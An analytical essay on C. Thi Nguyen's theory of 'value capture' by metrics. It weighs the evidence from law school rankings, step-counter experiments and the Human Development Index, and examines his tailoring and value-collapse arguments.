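People also adopt metrics because they make decisions easy to justify. Suppose a hiring committee is choosing between two historians. A member who prefers the one with more citations can point to a number, while a member who prefers the other has to explain what is original in her work, perhaps to colleagues from other departments who have never read anything like it. Porter calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide", and he thinks this is much of its appeal to officials.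 Philanthropy Daily, summarising his argument, describes numbers as a "technology of distance" that people turn to when they can't rely on local customs and personal trust.

Nguyen adds that people take being understood as a sign that they have understood something themselves. This is often reasonable, since someone who understands an idea can usually explain it. But designers make a metric easy to communicate by removing whatever was hard to explain, so its clarity is a less reliable sign of understanding. Nguyen draws on philosophers' accounts of understanding and on Porter's history, but the conclusion that metrics "invite excess trust" is his own inference.

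The need to justify decisions explains why people use metrics, but it doesn't explain as well why they adopt them as values. The committee member could cite the numbers in the meeting and still admire the other historian afterward. People who defend their choices in the same terms every day may gradually lose the habit of thinking in others, but that would need separate evidence.

The pleasure of having a clear goal comes closer to explaining the change in what people want. In ordinary life, people often struggle to say what they value, settle conflicts between their values, or know whether they have succeeded. A parent, for example, can't easily tell whether she did well this week. But someone who cares about a score knows what to do next and how much progress she has made. Nguyen calls this value clarity and thinks people are tempted to simplify their values to enjoy it.

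A score is even more attractive when others share it. Other people's values are confusing too, and Nguyen describes how hard it can be to explain why a sour cabbage casserole is so comforting, or why rock climbing feels wonderful and running never did. If everyone in a profession cares about citations, they can immediately understand one another's successes. Someone who still cares about something else has to keep explaining herself, which presumably gets more tiring as more of her colleagues start caring about citations.

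Nguyen bases this part of the argument on his theory of games and his own experience. He offers no experiments for it, but researchers could test it. If he is right, people who are especially uncomfortable with vague goals should be more prone to value capture, and newcomers should find a metric more attractive when they learn that their peers already use it, even if it brings them no reward.

He also sketches a reason why the same features appeal to both institutions and individuals. Both need policies, because neither can work out what to do from scratch every time. A person can live by a policy such as exercising until she gets a warm, cheerful feeling, since she can recognise the feeling. An institution can't write that into its rules, because its employees would apply it differently, so it needs much more explicit policies. Explicit policies are also very easy for a person to follow,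 and she may adopt one without noticing that her own feelings no longer play a part.

### Games and *The Score*

If clear goals are dangerous, games should be dangerous too, because they have the clearest goals of all. Nguyen takes up this puzzle in *The Score*.

Nguyen's account of games starts with the board game designer Reiner Knizia, who said that the scoring system was his most important tool because it sets the player's desires. A player who reads in the rules that she should collect sheep will want sheep for the next hour. Nguyen concludes that game designers work in the medium of agency, meaning that they give players new abilities and new things to want. The same cliff looks different to him depending on whether he means to climb it or paint it, and a game can produce that kind of change on demand.

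The player takes up this goal for the sake of something else. Nguyen's teacher Barbara Herman once told him that he was confusing a goal with a purpose. When friends come over to play cards, the goal is to win and the purpose is to have fun, so someone who loses but has a wonderful time has not wasted the evening. But the players have to try to win, or there will be no game to enjoy. Nguyen climbs to clear his head, but trying to clear it doesn't work, so he has to concentrate on the climb. He wants to be absorbed in the struggle, and reaching the top matters to him only while he is on the rock, just as winning matters to the card players only while they are playing.

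In the book, Nguyen argues that institutional scoring is harmful in a way game scoring isn't because people can easily change games but not metrics. He had first blamed the explicitness of institutional scoring, but after about a year he saw that scoring in games is just as explicit, and that this makes it easy to become absorbed in them. If a group of friends dislikes a rule, they can drop it or play something else. If a beginner scores 100 points in Mario by playing normally while an expert scores 10 on a speed run, nobody needs to decide who did better. Institutions do need to compare people's results, and they can't if everyone uses their own rules.

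His own climbing shows how a score can help at one time and hurt at another. Climbers agree on a difficulty rating for each route, and trying to climb harder routes taught him to control his body and to notice that movement could be beautiful. After about five years he stopped improving, and the same ratings began to spoil the sport for him. He didn't need anyone's approval to change his goal, so he switched to climbing moderate routes as elegantly as he could, and enjoyed climbing again.

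Mounk accepts much of this but thinks people can suffer as much from having no metric as from being ruled by one. He took up weightlifting less than a year before the interview, and much of his pleasure in it came from seeing the weights go up. He also describes talented people who drift without any measurable goal and are stuck twenty years later. Nguyen largely agrees, since he thinks people often need a blunt target to get into an activity at all.

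Mounk's example of people who turn a hobby into a job supports Nguyen's contrast but also complicates it. Someone who loves video games starts streaming them for a living, and after five or ten years she no longer enjoys them. The game and its scoring may not have changed, but she now needs to win to keep her audience, so she can no longer play badly for fun or try something new for a month. Whether a score is liberating seems to depend more on what else depends on it than on whether it belongs to a game.

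They disagree most sharply about prices. A price is a number that everyone understands, so by Porter's reasoning it should flatten people's values like any other metric. Mounk points out that one shopper can buy a cheap croissant to fill up while another pays ten times as much for a slight difference in taste, and both bakeries can stay in business. A book can succeed if a tiny fraction of the public buys it, whereas a philosopher may have to satisfy editors at a handful of journals who all want the same kind of work. Mounk tells Nguyen that the market values his writing more than the top journals would.

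Nguyen grants that prices leave room for different values, but he thinks they still fail to reflect what only a few people can appreciate. His wife's grandfather filled a house in San Diego with hidden staircases and secret rooms, and the family grew an elaborate food garden. After the grandparents died, buyers renovated the house for resale and tore all this out, because most people would not have paid for it. One might add that prices let people pursue different goals as long as they treat the price as a cost, as shoppers usually do. The risk of capture is greater for a baker who comes to judge her bread by its sales.

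The Fitbit is a harder case for the thesis of *The Score*. Its owner can take it off or choose a different target, and no institution needs to compare her steps with anyone else's. A step counter is therefore much closer to a game than to a grade point average in how easily people can change it, yet it is one of Nguyen's main examples of value capture. The difference may be that games end. Card players stop wanting to win when the evening is over and can then ask whether they had fun. A step counter starts again at zero every morning, so its owner has to choose when to stop and ask whether the walking is doing her any good. Nguyen could reply that the difference is the wearer's lack of control over what the device counts, but players of most video games lack that kind of control too.

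## Evidence from rankings, step counters and development indices

Nguyen says that whether value capture happens is an empirical question, and that social scientists have already documented it. His main evidence is a study of law school rankings, and he adds an anthropologist's account of the Human Development Index. Experiments have also examined what happens when people count their steps or the pages they read. All this research shows that numbers can change what people do. It is harder to show that they change what people care about, because someone who pursues a number for a reward can behave just like someone who has come to value the number itself.

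### The law school rankings

The magazine U.S. News & World Report first ranked law schools in 1987 by polling 183 deans, of whom 96 replied. In 1990 it began publishing annual rankings, using a formula that combined opinion surveys with statistics, and it soon gave every accredited American school a rank or a tier. Two researchers had ranked the top nine schools in the 1970s, so Nguyen's claim that there were no law school rankings before U.S. News is slightly too strong, but almost no one except academics and administrators used such lists.

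The sociologists Michael Sauder and Wendy Espeland carried out the main study of the ranking's effects. Their *Fear of Falling* (2007) draws on 140 long interviews with deans, professors, staff and others involved in legal education, representing 70 schools. They also spoke briefly to 92 applicants at an admissions fair, had an assistant follow an online bulletin board for applicants from October 2003 to May 2004, and analysed several years of admissions statistics. Nguyen relies on their later book, *Engines of Anxiety* (Espeland and Sauder 2016).

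During the period they studied, the formula had these parts:

| What U.S. News counted | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reputation among law school academics | 25% |
| Reputation among practising lawyers and judges | 15% |
| Entering students' scores on the LSAT, the admission test | 12.5% |
| Entering students' undergraduate grades | 10% |
| Share of applicants accepted | 2.5% |
| Graduates employed nine months after graduation | 12% |
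| Graduates employed at graduation | 6% |
| Graduates passing the bar exam | 2% |
| Spending per student on teaching, library and support | 9.75% |
| Students per faculty member | 3% |
| Other spending per student, mainly financial aid | 1.5% |
| Books in the library | 0.75% |

(Sauder and Espeland print 3% for the bar exam, but their own breakdown implies 2%, which also makes the weights add up to 100%.)

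The law school ranking formula left out teaching quality, diversity, the strength of the alumni network and tuition. According to Academe's book review *How Law School Rankings Change Legal Education*, students named these among the most important influences on their choice of school.

Nguyen says the ranking depends most on incoming students' grades and test scores and on graduates' employment rate. Reputation counts for more than either in the official weights, but he may be right about test scores in practice. Sauder and Espeland cite a 1998 analysis by Klein and Hamilton, which found that the median LSAT score of the entering class could explain 90% of the differences in rank. Schools with good reputations presumably also attract the students with the best scores, so the separate parts of the formula mostly favour the same schools.

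### Why schools chased a rank they despised

In 2005, 173 of 181 law school deans signed an annual public letter condemning the rankings. Yet their schools spent more on marketing to the people who filled in the reputation surveys, and on merit scholarships for applicants who would improve the entering class's statistics. Many career advisers had taken the job to help students find satisfying work, but they came to spend much of their time tracking down graduates to find out whether they had jobs (VanZandt, 2017, *Review of Engines of anxiety*).

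Some law schools manipulated their employment figures. Espeland and Sauder explain in a Good Authority interview, *Law school administrators would like al-Qaeda to go after U.S. News* (2016), that schools had typically counted graduates as employed only if they worked in law. Some schools then noticed that nobody had defined "employed" and began to count graduates who drove taxis or worked in fast food, which raised their employment rates dramatically. Other schools fell in the ranking as a result and adopted the looser count too, even if they thought it made the figure less useful.

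Deans went along with this mainly because applicants, employers and trustees took the rankings seriously, and because a bad year could cost them their jobs. Their staff were at risk too. Academe's review repeats a career services director's account of being fired by her dean after the school slipped from 36th to 38th. One administrator told Sauder and Espeland about wanting to ignore the rankings, but the university's president wouldn't allow it. People like this could see what they were giving up, so their interviews support Nguyen's view that schools may have faced only perverse incentives.

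A few of the interviews suggest that some people inside the schools also internalized the rankings. One dean described how hard it is when a school falls a tier even though it has improved, with more and better professors, more courses and a better library. One class's poor results on the bar exam had been enough to cause such a fall. The students were demoralized because they felt they were no longer at the kind of school they had chosen. If they were using the tier to judge how good their school was, this is close to application capture, but they may only have been worried about finding a job.

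Nguyen's summary describes greater changes at the schools than the 2007 report does. He says most gave up their distinctive missions, and those that didn't suffered steep falls in donations and student interest. Sauder and Espeland found that the rankings affected every school, but in different ways. Some schools that served disadvantaged students or trained public interest lawyers felt pressure to compromise. But one dean told each entering class that the school was proud to be in the bottom quartile, because it took chances on students and its graduates went into public service. This dean would have been nervous if the school had ever left the fourth tier. Deans also disagreed about whether a lower rank reduced alumni donations.

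Espeland and Sauder suggested that law schools might refuse to send U.S. News their data, as dental schools had done. In 2017, VanZandt, who teaches law, considered this no real choice, because U.S. News estimated any figures that a school withheld and the school would probably drop in the ranking. In November 2022, Yale announced that it would stop taking part, although it had long held first place. Harvard followed on the same day, and dozens of other schools withdrew over the next few months. U.S. News continued to rank them, using figures that law schools must publish to keep their accreditation. It also gave less weight to reputation surveys and more to employment and bar passage.

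The withdrawal is weak evidence that the leaders of these schools had not come to value rank above everything else, because the schools at the top had the least to lose and no school could leave the ranking altogether. A dean who stops submitting data still has to deal with applicants and trustees who look up the school's position.

Business schools face similar pressures, but five or six influential publications rank them. In 30 interviews, mostly at highly ranked schools, administrators told Sauder and Espeland that small changes in any one ranking mattered less and that outsiders were somewhat more sceptical of all the rankings. This fits the accounting experiments in which managers were less likely to confuse a strategy with its measure when their pay depended on several measures. When rankings disagree, it may be easier to remember that each is only an attempt to measure quality.

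### What applicants cared about

Sauder and Espeland found that applicants responded to rank. Their model compared each school with itself in different years, so lasting differences between schools could not produce the result. Within the top 50, a rise of one place brought an average of 19 more applications a year and raised the share of accepted students who enrolled by 0.2%. These figures don't show whether applicants valued rank itself or saw it as a route to a better job.

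The interviews at the admissions fair are mixed evidence of value capture. Applicants rated the influence of various sources on a scale from 1 to 5. The U.S. News rankings averaged 3.22, ahead of other guidebooks at 3.01, friends at 2.35 and parents at 2.18. An average near the middle of the scale doesn't suggest that the rankings dominated applicants' decisions, although captured applicants might not realise how much the rankings had influenced them. Sauder and Espeland also reanalysed interviews from the early 1990s with 37 students at a top-tier law school. More than 70% named the school's rank among their top three reasons for going there, though they may also have had other reasons.

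On the bulletin board, applicants started 118 threads about rankings in eight months. They discussed their chances of getting into particular schools and whether the rankings were accurate. Some asked how to choose between a scholarship at a lower-ranked school and a place at a higher-ranked one. An applicant who struggles with that choice is still weighing rank against something else. But applicants also described schools by tier even in threads about other subjects, and they often didn't question how U.S. News had assigned the tiers.

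Nguyen says that rankings came to dominate most students' choice of school, and that a majority seemed to care about them directly. The 2007 report supports a weaker claim, that students paid attention to rankings largely because they expected employers to do so. The legal scholar Russell Korobkin, whom Sauder and Espeland cite, argued that this can make sense even if the rankings carry no information about the quality of the education. If the best students go to highly ranked schools, law firms have a reason to recruit there, which in turn gives the best students a reason to go. Students and firms can therefore follow the ranking without caring about it for its own sake.

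Employers' behaviour is less clear. In a 2004 survey of 221 law firm representatives, 83.6% said they had consulted the U.S. News rankings. Most of the administrators who spoke to Sauder and Espeland also believed that rank affected hiring, but others said it had virtually no effect, because firms relied on personal relationships and their own knowledge of the schools. If applicants overestimate how much employers care about rank, they are mistaken about the job market, but this is not value capture, because they are responding to an incentive they believe exists.

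How applicants felt about themselves is better evidence of internalisation. Espeland and Sauder found that many treated the rankings as a verdict on their own abilities and saw rejection by a first-tier school as a personal failure. The prospect of a worse job explains a rejected applicant's disappointment better than it explains her thinking less of herself. An associate dean also told the researchers about students who had chosen a school because it was in the top ten and "forgot all their other values". Some of them were unhappy once they arrived, and dealing with them was part of the dean's job. This sounds very much like capture, but the dean mostly saw the cases that had gone wrong. The students' unhappiness also suggests that their other values had not disappeared.

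This evidence doesn't show what the same applicants would have cared about without the ranking. U.S. News had already been publishing its annual ranking for 13 years when the researchers began to follow the bulletin board. Applicants in the 1980s may have been just as keen on prestige, and may have learned which schools had it from their professors or families. Some applicants probably internalised the ranking, but the research doesn't show how many.

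### Counting steps, pages and coloured shapes

Experiments can deal with this problem by randomly choosing who sees a number. *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (Etkin, 2016) reports six such experiments. Participants coloured in shapes, walked or read, and some could see a running count of how much they had done. Nobody paid them for doing more. The table compares participants with and without a counter.

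| Activity | Participants | Amount with / without counter | Enjoyment (1–7) with / without counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Colouring, 10 minutes | 105 | 8.68 / 6.91 shapes | 4.63 / 5.13 |
| 2. Walking, one day | 91 | 7.97 / 7.01 (log of steps) | 4.82 / 5.33 |
| 3. Walking, one day | 100 | 8.06 / 7.28 (log of steps) | 4.47 / 5.21 |
| 4. Reading, 8 minutes | 310 | 16.14 / 13.44 pages | 5.19 / 5.97 |
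| 5. Reading, 8 minutes | 236 | 12.58 / 10.56 pages | 5.27 / 5.64 |
| 6. Reading, 8 minutes | 66 | 16.70 / 14.36 pages | 4.68 / 5.37 |

(The enjoyment scores for experiment 4 are for people who received no extra description of reading. The page counts for experiment 5 are for people who did not have to memorise a number as they read.)

In the walking experiments, everyone carried a pedometer, but Etkin taped some shut so that the wearers couldn't see their step counts. The table gives logarithms because a few very high or low counts would distort an ordinary average. Very low counts can also distort an average of logarithms, so converting these figures back into steps would not reliably show that people with a visible counter walked more than twice as far.

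People enjoyed walking less with a step counter even when they could choose whether to use it. In the second experiment, Etkin offered pedometers to one group, and all but four people accepted. Those who accepted enjoyed walking less than the group with taped pedometers. In the third experiment, one group could look at the counter or ignore it. About 71% looked, and the group as a whole enjoyed walking as little as people who were told to look. In a separate survey, people predicted that counting their steps would make walking more enjoyable.

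Etkin argues that a counter draws attention to output, which makes an enjoyable activity feel like work. To test this, she told some readers in the fourth experiment that reading was useful and educational. Without a counter, they enjoyed reading less than people who weren't told this (5.18 compared with 5.97), and adding a counter did not reduce their enjoyment further. To check whether any interruption would have the same effect, she ran a follow-up to the colouring experiment in which the control group saw a random letter change after each shape. People who saw a count still enjoyed colouring less than the control group.

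In the last two experiments, Etkin tested what happened once the counter was gone. In the fifth, everyone read for two more minutes without one. People who had previously seen a page count read 3.75 pages, compared with 4.20 for the others. In the sixth, she asked people whether they wanted to keep reading or do something else, and 27.3% of those who had been able to see a count chose to read, compared with 48.5% of the rest. She reports this difference as statistically significant (p = .041), but the percentages correspond to 9 of 33 people and 16 of 33, and a standard chi-squared test on those numbers gives a p-value of about .08. The differences in enjoyment in the first and fifth experiments also fell just short of significance at the usual .05 threshold. All six results are in the same direction, but several are individually weak.

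Even if we accept all of Etkin's findings, they are not evidence of value capture. A captured reader would judge her reading by the number of pages, and would probably want to keep adding to it. Etkin's participants did more while they could see the count and less once it was gone. They could also tell that they were enjoying themselves less, so the count had not replaced enjoyment as their standard. This is closer to the crowding out of motives that economists study. Etkin herself argues that the counter did not give people a new goal, partly on the grounds that its effect was no greater for people with a strong need for achievement.

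In a further study, she did set a goal, telling half of 300 participants to read as many pages as possible. A page count again reduced enjoyment among people without this goal, but it seemed to increase enjoyment among those who had it (p = .079). If this result holds up, a score may be unpleasant for people reading for fun but satisfying for people who have adopted it as their aim. That would fit Nguyen's claim that captured people need not be miserable, and it would make low enjoyment a poor sign of capture.

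These experiments were short, and the effects of wearing a pedometer for a day may tell us little about the effects of wearing one for a year. Step counters can also help people become more active, as their buyers hope. Live Science reports a June 2015 study in which fitness trackers raised older women's activity over four months. Pettinico and Milne (2017), in *Living by the numbers*, found that people expected to be more motivated to change their behaviour in several areas of life if they could quantify it. Neither result shows whether the number displaced people's own values. The women may have used their trackers in a controlled way to become healthier, and people can expect to be motivated without later coming to care about steps.

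We can't find out whether trackers change people's values by comparing people who wear them with people who don't. In *Consumer Demand for Personal Quantification*, Pan, Reiff and Etkin (2024) used surveys, experiments and field data, with a total sample of 8,101, and found that people prefer to quantify behaviour they already consider important. Someone who wears a step counter and cares a great deal about walking may therefore have cared about it before she bought the device.

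### A ranking without a prize

The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income into a single score for each country. Nguyen takes his account of it from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry's book *The Seductions of Quantification*. The committee behind the index published it with a long report on the many dimensions of quality of life, and clearly warned that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. According to Merry, readers largely ignored the report. Governments around the world became very invested in improving their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it.

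Nguyen thinks a metric captured entire governments here. The case is useful evidence because it lacks the most obvious alternative explanation, material incentives. A law school that falls in the rankings loses applicants, and its dean may lose a job, but the UN does not pay countries to rise in the index. If this was capture, the warning also shows that capture can happen even when a metric's makers do not oversell it.

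But a government can have other incentives to care about its rank. Ministers may expect a rise to please voters or impress foreign investors, and a fall to give the opposition grounds for attack. They would then be pursuing the rank for what it brings them, as the deans did. It is also hard to say what a government values, because a minister might boast about the index in a speech while the people who write the budget ignore it.

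Cases where the index and good policy conflict would be more informative. The index measures education by years of schooling, so a government could raise its score by keeping pupils in school longer even if they learned little. Suppose officials believed that training teachers would do more good, but chose longer schooling because of the index and then counted the higher score as proof that education had improved. That would be strong evidence of application capture. If they privately regretted the choice and made it only to win an election, they would be responding to an incentive.

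### What a direct test would measure

A direct test of value capture would have to record what people cared about before they saw the metric. Researchers could recruit students who are thinking about law school but have not yet looked at a ranking, and interview them about what they want from a legal education. They would then show the ranking to a randomly chosen half and give the others ordinary descriptions of the schools. Random assignment would let the researchers separate the effect of the ranking from the ambitions students already had.

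Some months later, every student would see pairs of schools with their ranks and choose one school from each pair. In some pairs, the lower-ranked school would offer more of what the student had originally said she wanted, and the researchers would tell her that graduates of both schools did equally well in the job market. A student who cares about rank only because of jobs would then have no reason to prefer the higher-ranked school. If the students who had spent months with the ranking still chose that school much more often than the other students did, they would probably have come to care about rank for its own sake. Some might not believe what they were told about jobs, or might want to impress their friends, so the researchers would also need to ask students why they chose as they did.

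The researchers could measure domination by varying what the students had to give up. A student might accept a slightly larger class to attend a school ranked ten places higher, but refuse to give up a scholarship worth $20,000 a year. Rank influences her decision but doesn't dominate it. Rank would dominate if she kept choosing the higher-ranked school whatever the other one offered.

Application capture requires a different measure, because the student's stated values stay the same. The researchers could recruit students who say they want good teaching, tell some of them how the schools rank, and then ask all of them to sit in on classes and rate them. They would then show all the students evidence that rank is a poor guide to teaching. A student who uses rank as a controlled proxy should change her ratings or give rank less weight, whereas a captured student would keep treating the higher-ranked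 school's classes as better. In a long trial of step counters, researchers could similarly ask people what made a week good, and whether they changed their target when their knees hurt or a friend invited them to dinner.

The first interview could affect the result. Nguyen's definition covers people whose values are still half formed, and an hour spent discussing what they want might help them work it out, which could protect them from capture. The researchers could check this by adding a group of students who see the ranking without the first interview. If these students followed rank more closely than the interviewed students, that would also be some evidence that thinking through one's values helps prevent capture.

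## The argument that ready-made values fit people badly

Evidence that a ranking had replaced what some students used to care about would not by itself show that the change was bad for them. The students may be happy with their new standard, and judging them by the old one assumes that it was better, when people often do well to give up values they once held. To show that capture harms people, Nguyen needs a way to compare the two values without that assumption.

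Nguyen considers three explanations of the harm. The first is that shaping your own values is good in itself, though he leaves open whether this is true. The second is that fully explicit values leave out too much of what people care about. The third, which the 2024 article develops, is that values made for large institutions fit particular people badly.

### The tailoring argument

Nguyen calls the third explanation the tailoring argument. He doesn't number its steps, but it has five premises:

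1. A person's life tends to go better when her values fit her character and circumstances.
2. To find values that fit, she has to live under them for a while and adjust them in response to how it goes.
3. She can tell how it is going much better than a distant institution can.
4. Institutions design metrics for their own purposes, and individuals can't easily adjust them.
5. A captured person adopts such a metric and leaves it as it is.

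So her values will probably serve her worse than the ones she would have reached by adjusting them herself.

The argument shows only that ready-made values are likely to fit badly, since some fit perfectly, as a jacket bought off the rack sometimes does. The conclusion also depends on what the person would have done otherwise. A step count may be a poor substitute for the love of movement a woman would have developed by trying several sports, but a clear improvement if she would never have tried any.

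The argument concerns specific values, such as wanting to run a faster marathon, more than general ones such as happiness or health. Nguyen avoided most physical activity for the first twenty years of his life because he thought exercise meant running on a treadmill to burn calories. Then he tried several sports and found they had little in common. Long-distance running calmed him, while trail running was thrilling because he had to keep reacting to the ground. Deadlifting took intense concentration. Rock climbing was a kind of puzzle that he solved by moving gracefully.

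Even climbers want different things from climbing. Some look for danger, some for easy routes in beautiful places, and some for extremely hard moves on the roof of a cave eight feet off the ground. All of them could say that they value exercise, but they would not enjoy one another's climbs.

### Millgram's practical induction

Nguyen takes the second premise from *Practical Induction* (1997) by the philosopher Elijah Millgram. In ordinary induction, people draw general conclusions from particular observations. Millgram thinks they learn what to pursue in a similar way. For example, a filmmaker learns whether to make films that play with genre conventions by trying it and seeing what happens, rather than by deducing the answer from a definition of the good life.

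Often the goal comes with a job. A new novelist may start to care about making her characters realistic, and a new Montessori teacher about helping very young children become independent. After living with the goal for some time, they may feel interested and savour the details of their lives, or they may feel bored and listless. Millgram treats these feelings as evidence of how well the goal suits the person, and thinks people need to respond to that evidence to flourish. He mostly discusses large changes, such as leaving a career in a midlife crisis, but Nguyen applies the same idea to small ones.

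His main example is his own switch from chasing difficulty ratings to climbing elegantly. While he was chasing ratings, he felt tormented by his lack of progress, and his climbing days were full of exhaustion and dread. After the switch, he became more aware of how he was moving and came home from climbing trips restored and happy. He says that other climbers flourish while chasing difficulty, so his dread was evidence that the goal was wrong for him in particular. He could hardly have known this before he tried it.

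By Nguyen's standard, a walker captured by her step count is worse off if her life goes worse than it would have under a better-fitting value, whatever she used to care about. Her step count won't show the loss, but she can still be bored, and her knees can still hurt. Nguyen has a plainer version for readers who find "flourishing" too mysterious. If people treat interest as a reason to carry on and boredom as a reason to change something, they will probably end up with more interesting lives.

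Practical induction has to start with something, though, and people often start with a ready-made goal. Nguyen took the difficulty scale from other climbers unchanged. Games are an easy source of such goals. His earlier article, *Games and the Art of Agency*, suggests that games form a library of ways to act. According to *Coverage Shortfalls at the Library of Agency*, a commentary on that article, people can try these out before deciding which suits them. So there is nothing wrong with adopting an outside value unchanged for a time, but it becomes a problem when experience can no longer change it.

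Groups can tailor their values too. Improvising comedians follow the rule "Yes, and", accepting whatever another performer suggests and building on it. They refined this rule over many performances, and it works very well on stage. Nguyen asks readers to imagine it in analytic philosophy, which he describes as a century-long experiment in harsh criticism. He also borrows an example from Jane Jacobs's writing on city life. People in dense cities avoid eye contact and keep out of their neighbours' conversations, because they would be overwhelmed if every passer-by wanted to chat. Friendliness to strangers makes more sense where there are fewer of them. The useful feedback for a group is less about private feelings than about whether the scenes are funny or the street is bearable to live on.

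### Why a person may know better than an institution

Nguyen supports the third premise with an analogy to democracy. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that democratic decisions can be better as well as fairer, because citizens know things about their own circumstances that help produce laws that fit. Nguyen argues similarly about values that a climber knows her own moods, history and surroundings in far more detail than anyone designing a rating for all climbers. He also cites the economist Friedrich Hayek for the point that central decision-makers can serve only the average person.

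Suppose three climbers can each give difficulty any weight from 0 to 10 when choosing routes, and would be happiest with weights of 2, 5 and 8. Each climber's loss is the square of the difference between the weight she uses and the one that suits her best, so large mismatches count for much more than small ones.

| How the climbers set the weight | Average loss |
|---|---|
| All three use 5, the average of their best weights | 6 |
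| All three use 8, because difficulty is easy to compare | 15 |
| Each looks for her own best weight and misses by 1 | 1 |
| Each looks for her own best weight and misses by 3 | 9 |

In general, if all the climbers use a shared weight s, their average squared error is V + (s − m)², where m is the average of their best weights and V is the variance of those weights, a measure of how much they differ. If they each set their own weight, their average squared error is E. They do better on average setting their own weights if E is smaller than V + (s − m)².

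The term (s − m)² is the loss from choosing a standard for the institution's convenience instead of the climbers' benefit. A well-meaning designer could reduce it to zero by choosing the average. But she could not get rid of V because, as Hayek argued, no single number suits people who differ.

Tailoring can also do worse than a shared weight. Climbers who misjudge themselves by 3 would be better off if they all used the average, though they would still do better choosing their own weights than using the weight of 8. If the climbers were nearly identical, even small mistakes would make tailoring the worse choice. Whether the third premise holds therefore depends on how much people differ and how well they read their own experience, and both vary from one domain to another.

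### Choosing the device once

Someone who buys a step counter to get herself walking may seem to have already deliberated about her values. She thought about what she wanted and knowingly chose a device that would push her towards it.

Nguyen's argument applies whether or not a person consented to the values she adopts. He says that shaping your own values is instrumentally good because it produces values that fit you. A fully informed person can knowingly choose values that fit her badly. He compares her to someone who accepts the licence agreement on a new phone. The phone's owner has technically consented and is technically responsible, but she could only take the whole package or leave it. The buyer of a Fitbit likewise has no say in how it counts steps.

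The second premise also explains why one act of reflection is not enough. When the woman buys the device, she has never lived by a step count, so she may not foresee that she will spend her evenings pacing the kitchen because she is 3,000 steps short. Even if the count suits her at first, it may stop suiting her when she hurts a knee or has a child. She could decide in the shop to review the device every three months. This would answer Nguyen's worry, but only because she would then be using the count as a controlled proxy.

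### Contented capture and value collapse

The tailoring argument is harder to defend for people who are captured and happy, such as Nguyen's energetic capitalist who cares only about money. If interest and engagement are signs that a value fits, this man's feedback is excellent, and practical induction gives him no reason to change. Nguyen could reply that the man would flourish even more with richer values, but the man has no evidence of this from his own experience.

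Nguyen's second argument, called value collapse, suggests why he might never find out. According to the abstract of the 2022 Royal Institute of Philosophy lecture *Value Collapse*, values control what people look at and how carefully they look. A very clear value sets a firm boundary around what matters. People pay less attention to anything outside that boundary, so they are less likely to have the experiences that would show them its worth. A vague value lets people consider more things. Someone who wants "a good education" may wonder whether a drawing class would be part of it, but if she wants the highest possible grade point average, she can dismiss drawing as soon as she hears that it is graded harshly.

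The capitalist treats new candidates for value the same way. Art and philosophy don't make money, so he ignores them and never spends the afternoon in a gallery that might have changed his mind. His contentment is weak evidence that money is the best value for him, because he has compared it with so little.

This argument is against making values explicit, whereas the tailoring argument is against poor fit. It would apply even to a target that a woman designed for herself, if she treated it as a complete account of what she cared about. Nguyen also applies it to organisations. The abstract of another talk, *Value Collapse* at the University of Oslo, mentions mission statements, learning outcomes and attempts to quantify well-being, all of which seem to him to leave out something crucial. He explores the possibility that the fault lies in spelling values out at all, rather than in badly chosen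 metrics.

This argument has less evidence behind it than the claim that institutions simplify. White (2024), in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, accepts a version of the theory but says that Nguyen's own version could be criticized as empirically inadequate. To strengthen it, he draws on research in psychology and neuroscience on how people direct their attention. Psychologists used to explain attention by a person's current goals and striking things in her surroundings, such as a flash of light. White cites work showing that other influences matter too, including what she has attended to before and been rewarded for. Someone who has been rewarded for steps for years might therefore notice opportunities to walk and overlook other things. But this research doesn't show that explicit values narrow attention more than vague ones do. A pianist who loves music but can't put that love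 into words may overlook sport as much as the capitalist overlooks art.

A simple, explicit goal can even lead people to notice things they weren't looking for. brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2026), a collection of quotations from *The Score*, includes Nguyen's description of fly-fishing. "Catching fish is the goal—but not the purpose—of fly-fishing," he writes. He learns what to look for in a river by trying to catch fish. After enough time there, he notices which insects appear at which hour, that the first mayflies tend to arrive with the hummingbirds, and that wild asparagus comes up for a week in early spring.

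Metrics can presumably do the same. A man who starts walking to raise his step count may discover that he likes his neighbourhood at six in the morning. Nguyen can accept this, because the angler is free to care about the mayflies even though they don't help his catch. If he judged each day on the river only by how many fish he caught, he would have no reason to linger over the mayflies. So value collapse is most plausible when people treat an explicit goal as all that matters, and much less plausible when they use it to get started.

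### Weakness of will

Many people know what is good for them and don't do it. Jane McGonigal, who argues for gamification in *Reality Is Broken* (2011), thinks it can do good because it makes monotonous tasks fun. According to Ridge, McGonigal hopes to use the motivating power of games to address problems as large as hunger and resource scarcity. Even the modest version of this idea challenges Nguyen's argument. If a woman has wanted to exercise for ten years and a step counter finally gets her to do it, the device has served her values better than her reflection did.

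Nguyen agrees that such devices seem to work. He answers in part that the woman can use her step count as a controlled proxy. This may not always be possible, because some of a score's power to motivate may come from caring about it without reservation. A person who keeps reminding herself that steps don't really matter may not go for a walk.

Ridge's cases are harder to answer because the damage in them comes from weighing each decision carefully. Tampere University's *Value capture in gamification can help deal with addiction* summarises his example of a person at risk of alcoholism. The chance that any one drink will make him an alcoholic is low. If he always believed that the next drink would do it, he would usually be wrong, but the belief would protect him. Ridge calls these situations sequential choice problems. A smoker faces one too. No single cigarette makes much difference to her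 health, so if she judges each one separately and accurately, she may smoke them all. She does better with a crude rule that treats every cigarette as far more important than it is.

A defender of Nguyen can point out that a rule may be rigid from day to day and still open to review. The smoker might count her smoke-free days for the sake of her lungs, refuse to reconsider on any particular evening, and review the rule once a year. She would get most of the protection without coming to value the count for its own sake. But even a yearly review is unsafe for some addicted people. They feel restless and joyless without cigarettes, and under practical induction those feelings would count as evidence against quitting. In these cases the second premise fails, because the addiction has distorted the feedback meant to guide the adjustment.

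### Misreading boredom

People who aren't addicted to anything can misread their feelings too. *In search of boredom* (Danckert and Elpidorou, 2023) proposes that boredom signals that a person has moved out of the best range of mental engagement. She may see no meaning in what she is doing, or she may simply be having trouble paying attention. She can't tell which from the feeling alone, so a bored scholar may not know whether she needs a new research question or a week's holiday.

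In-Mind's *Bug or feature* gives the example of a student who is bored in an introductory statistics class because she would prefer advanced topics and could learn them. If she concluded from her boredom that she disliked statistics, she would drop a subject that suits her.

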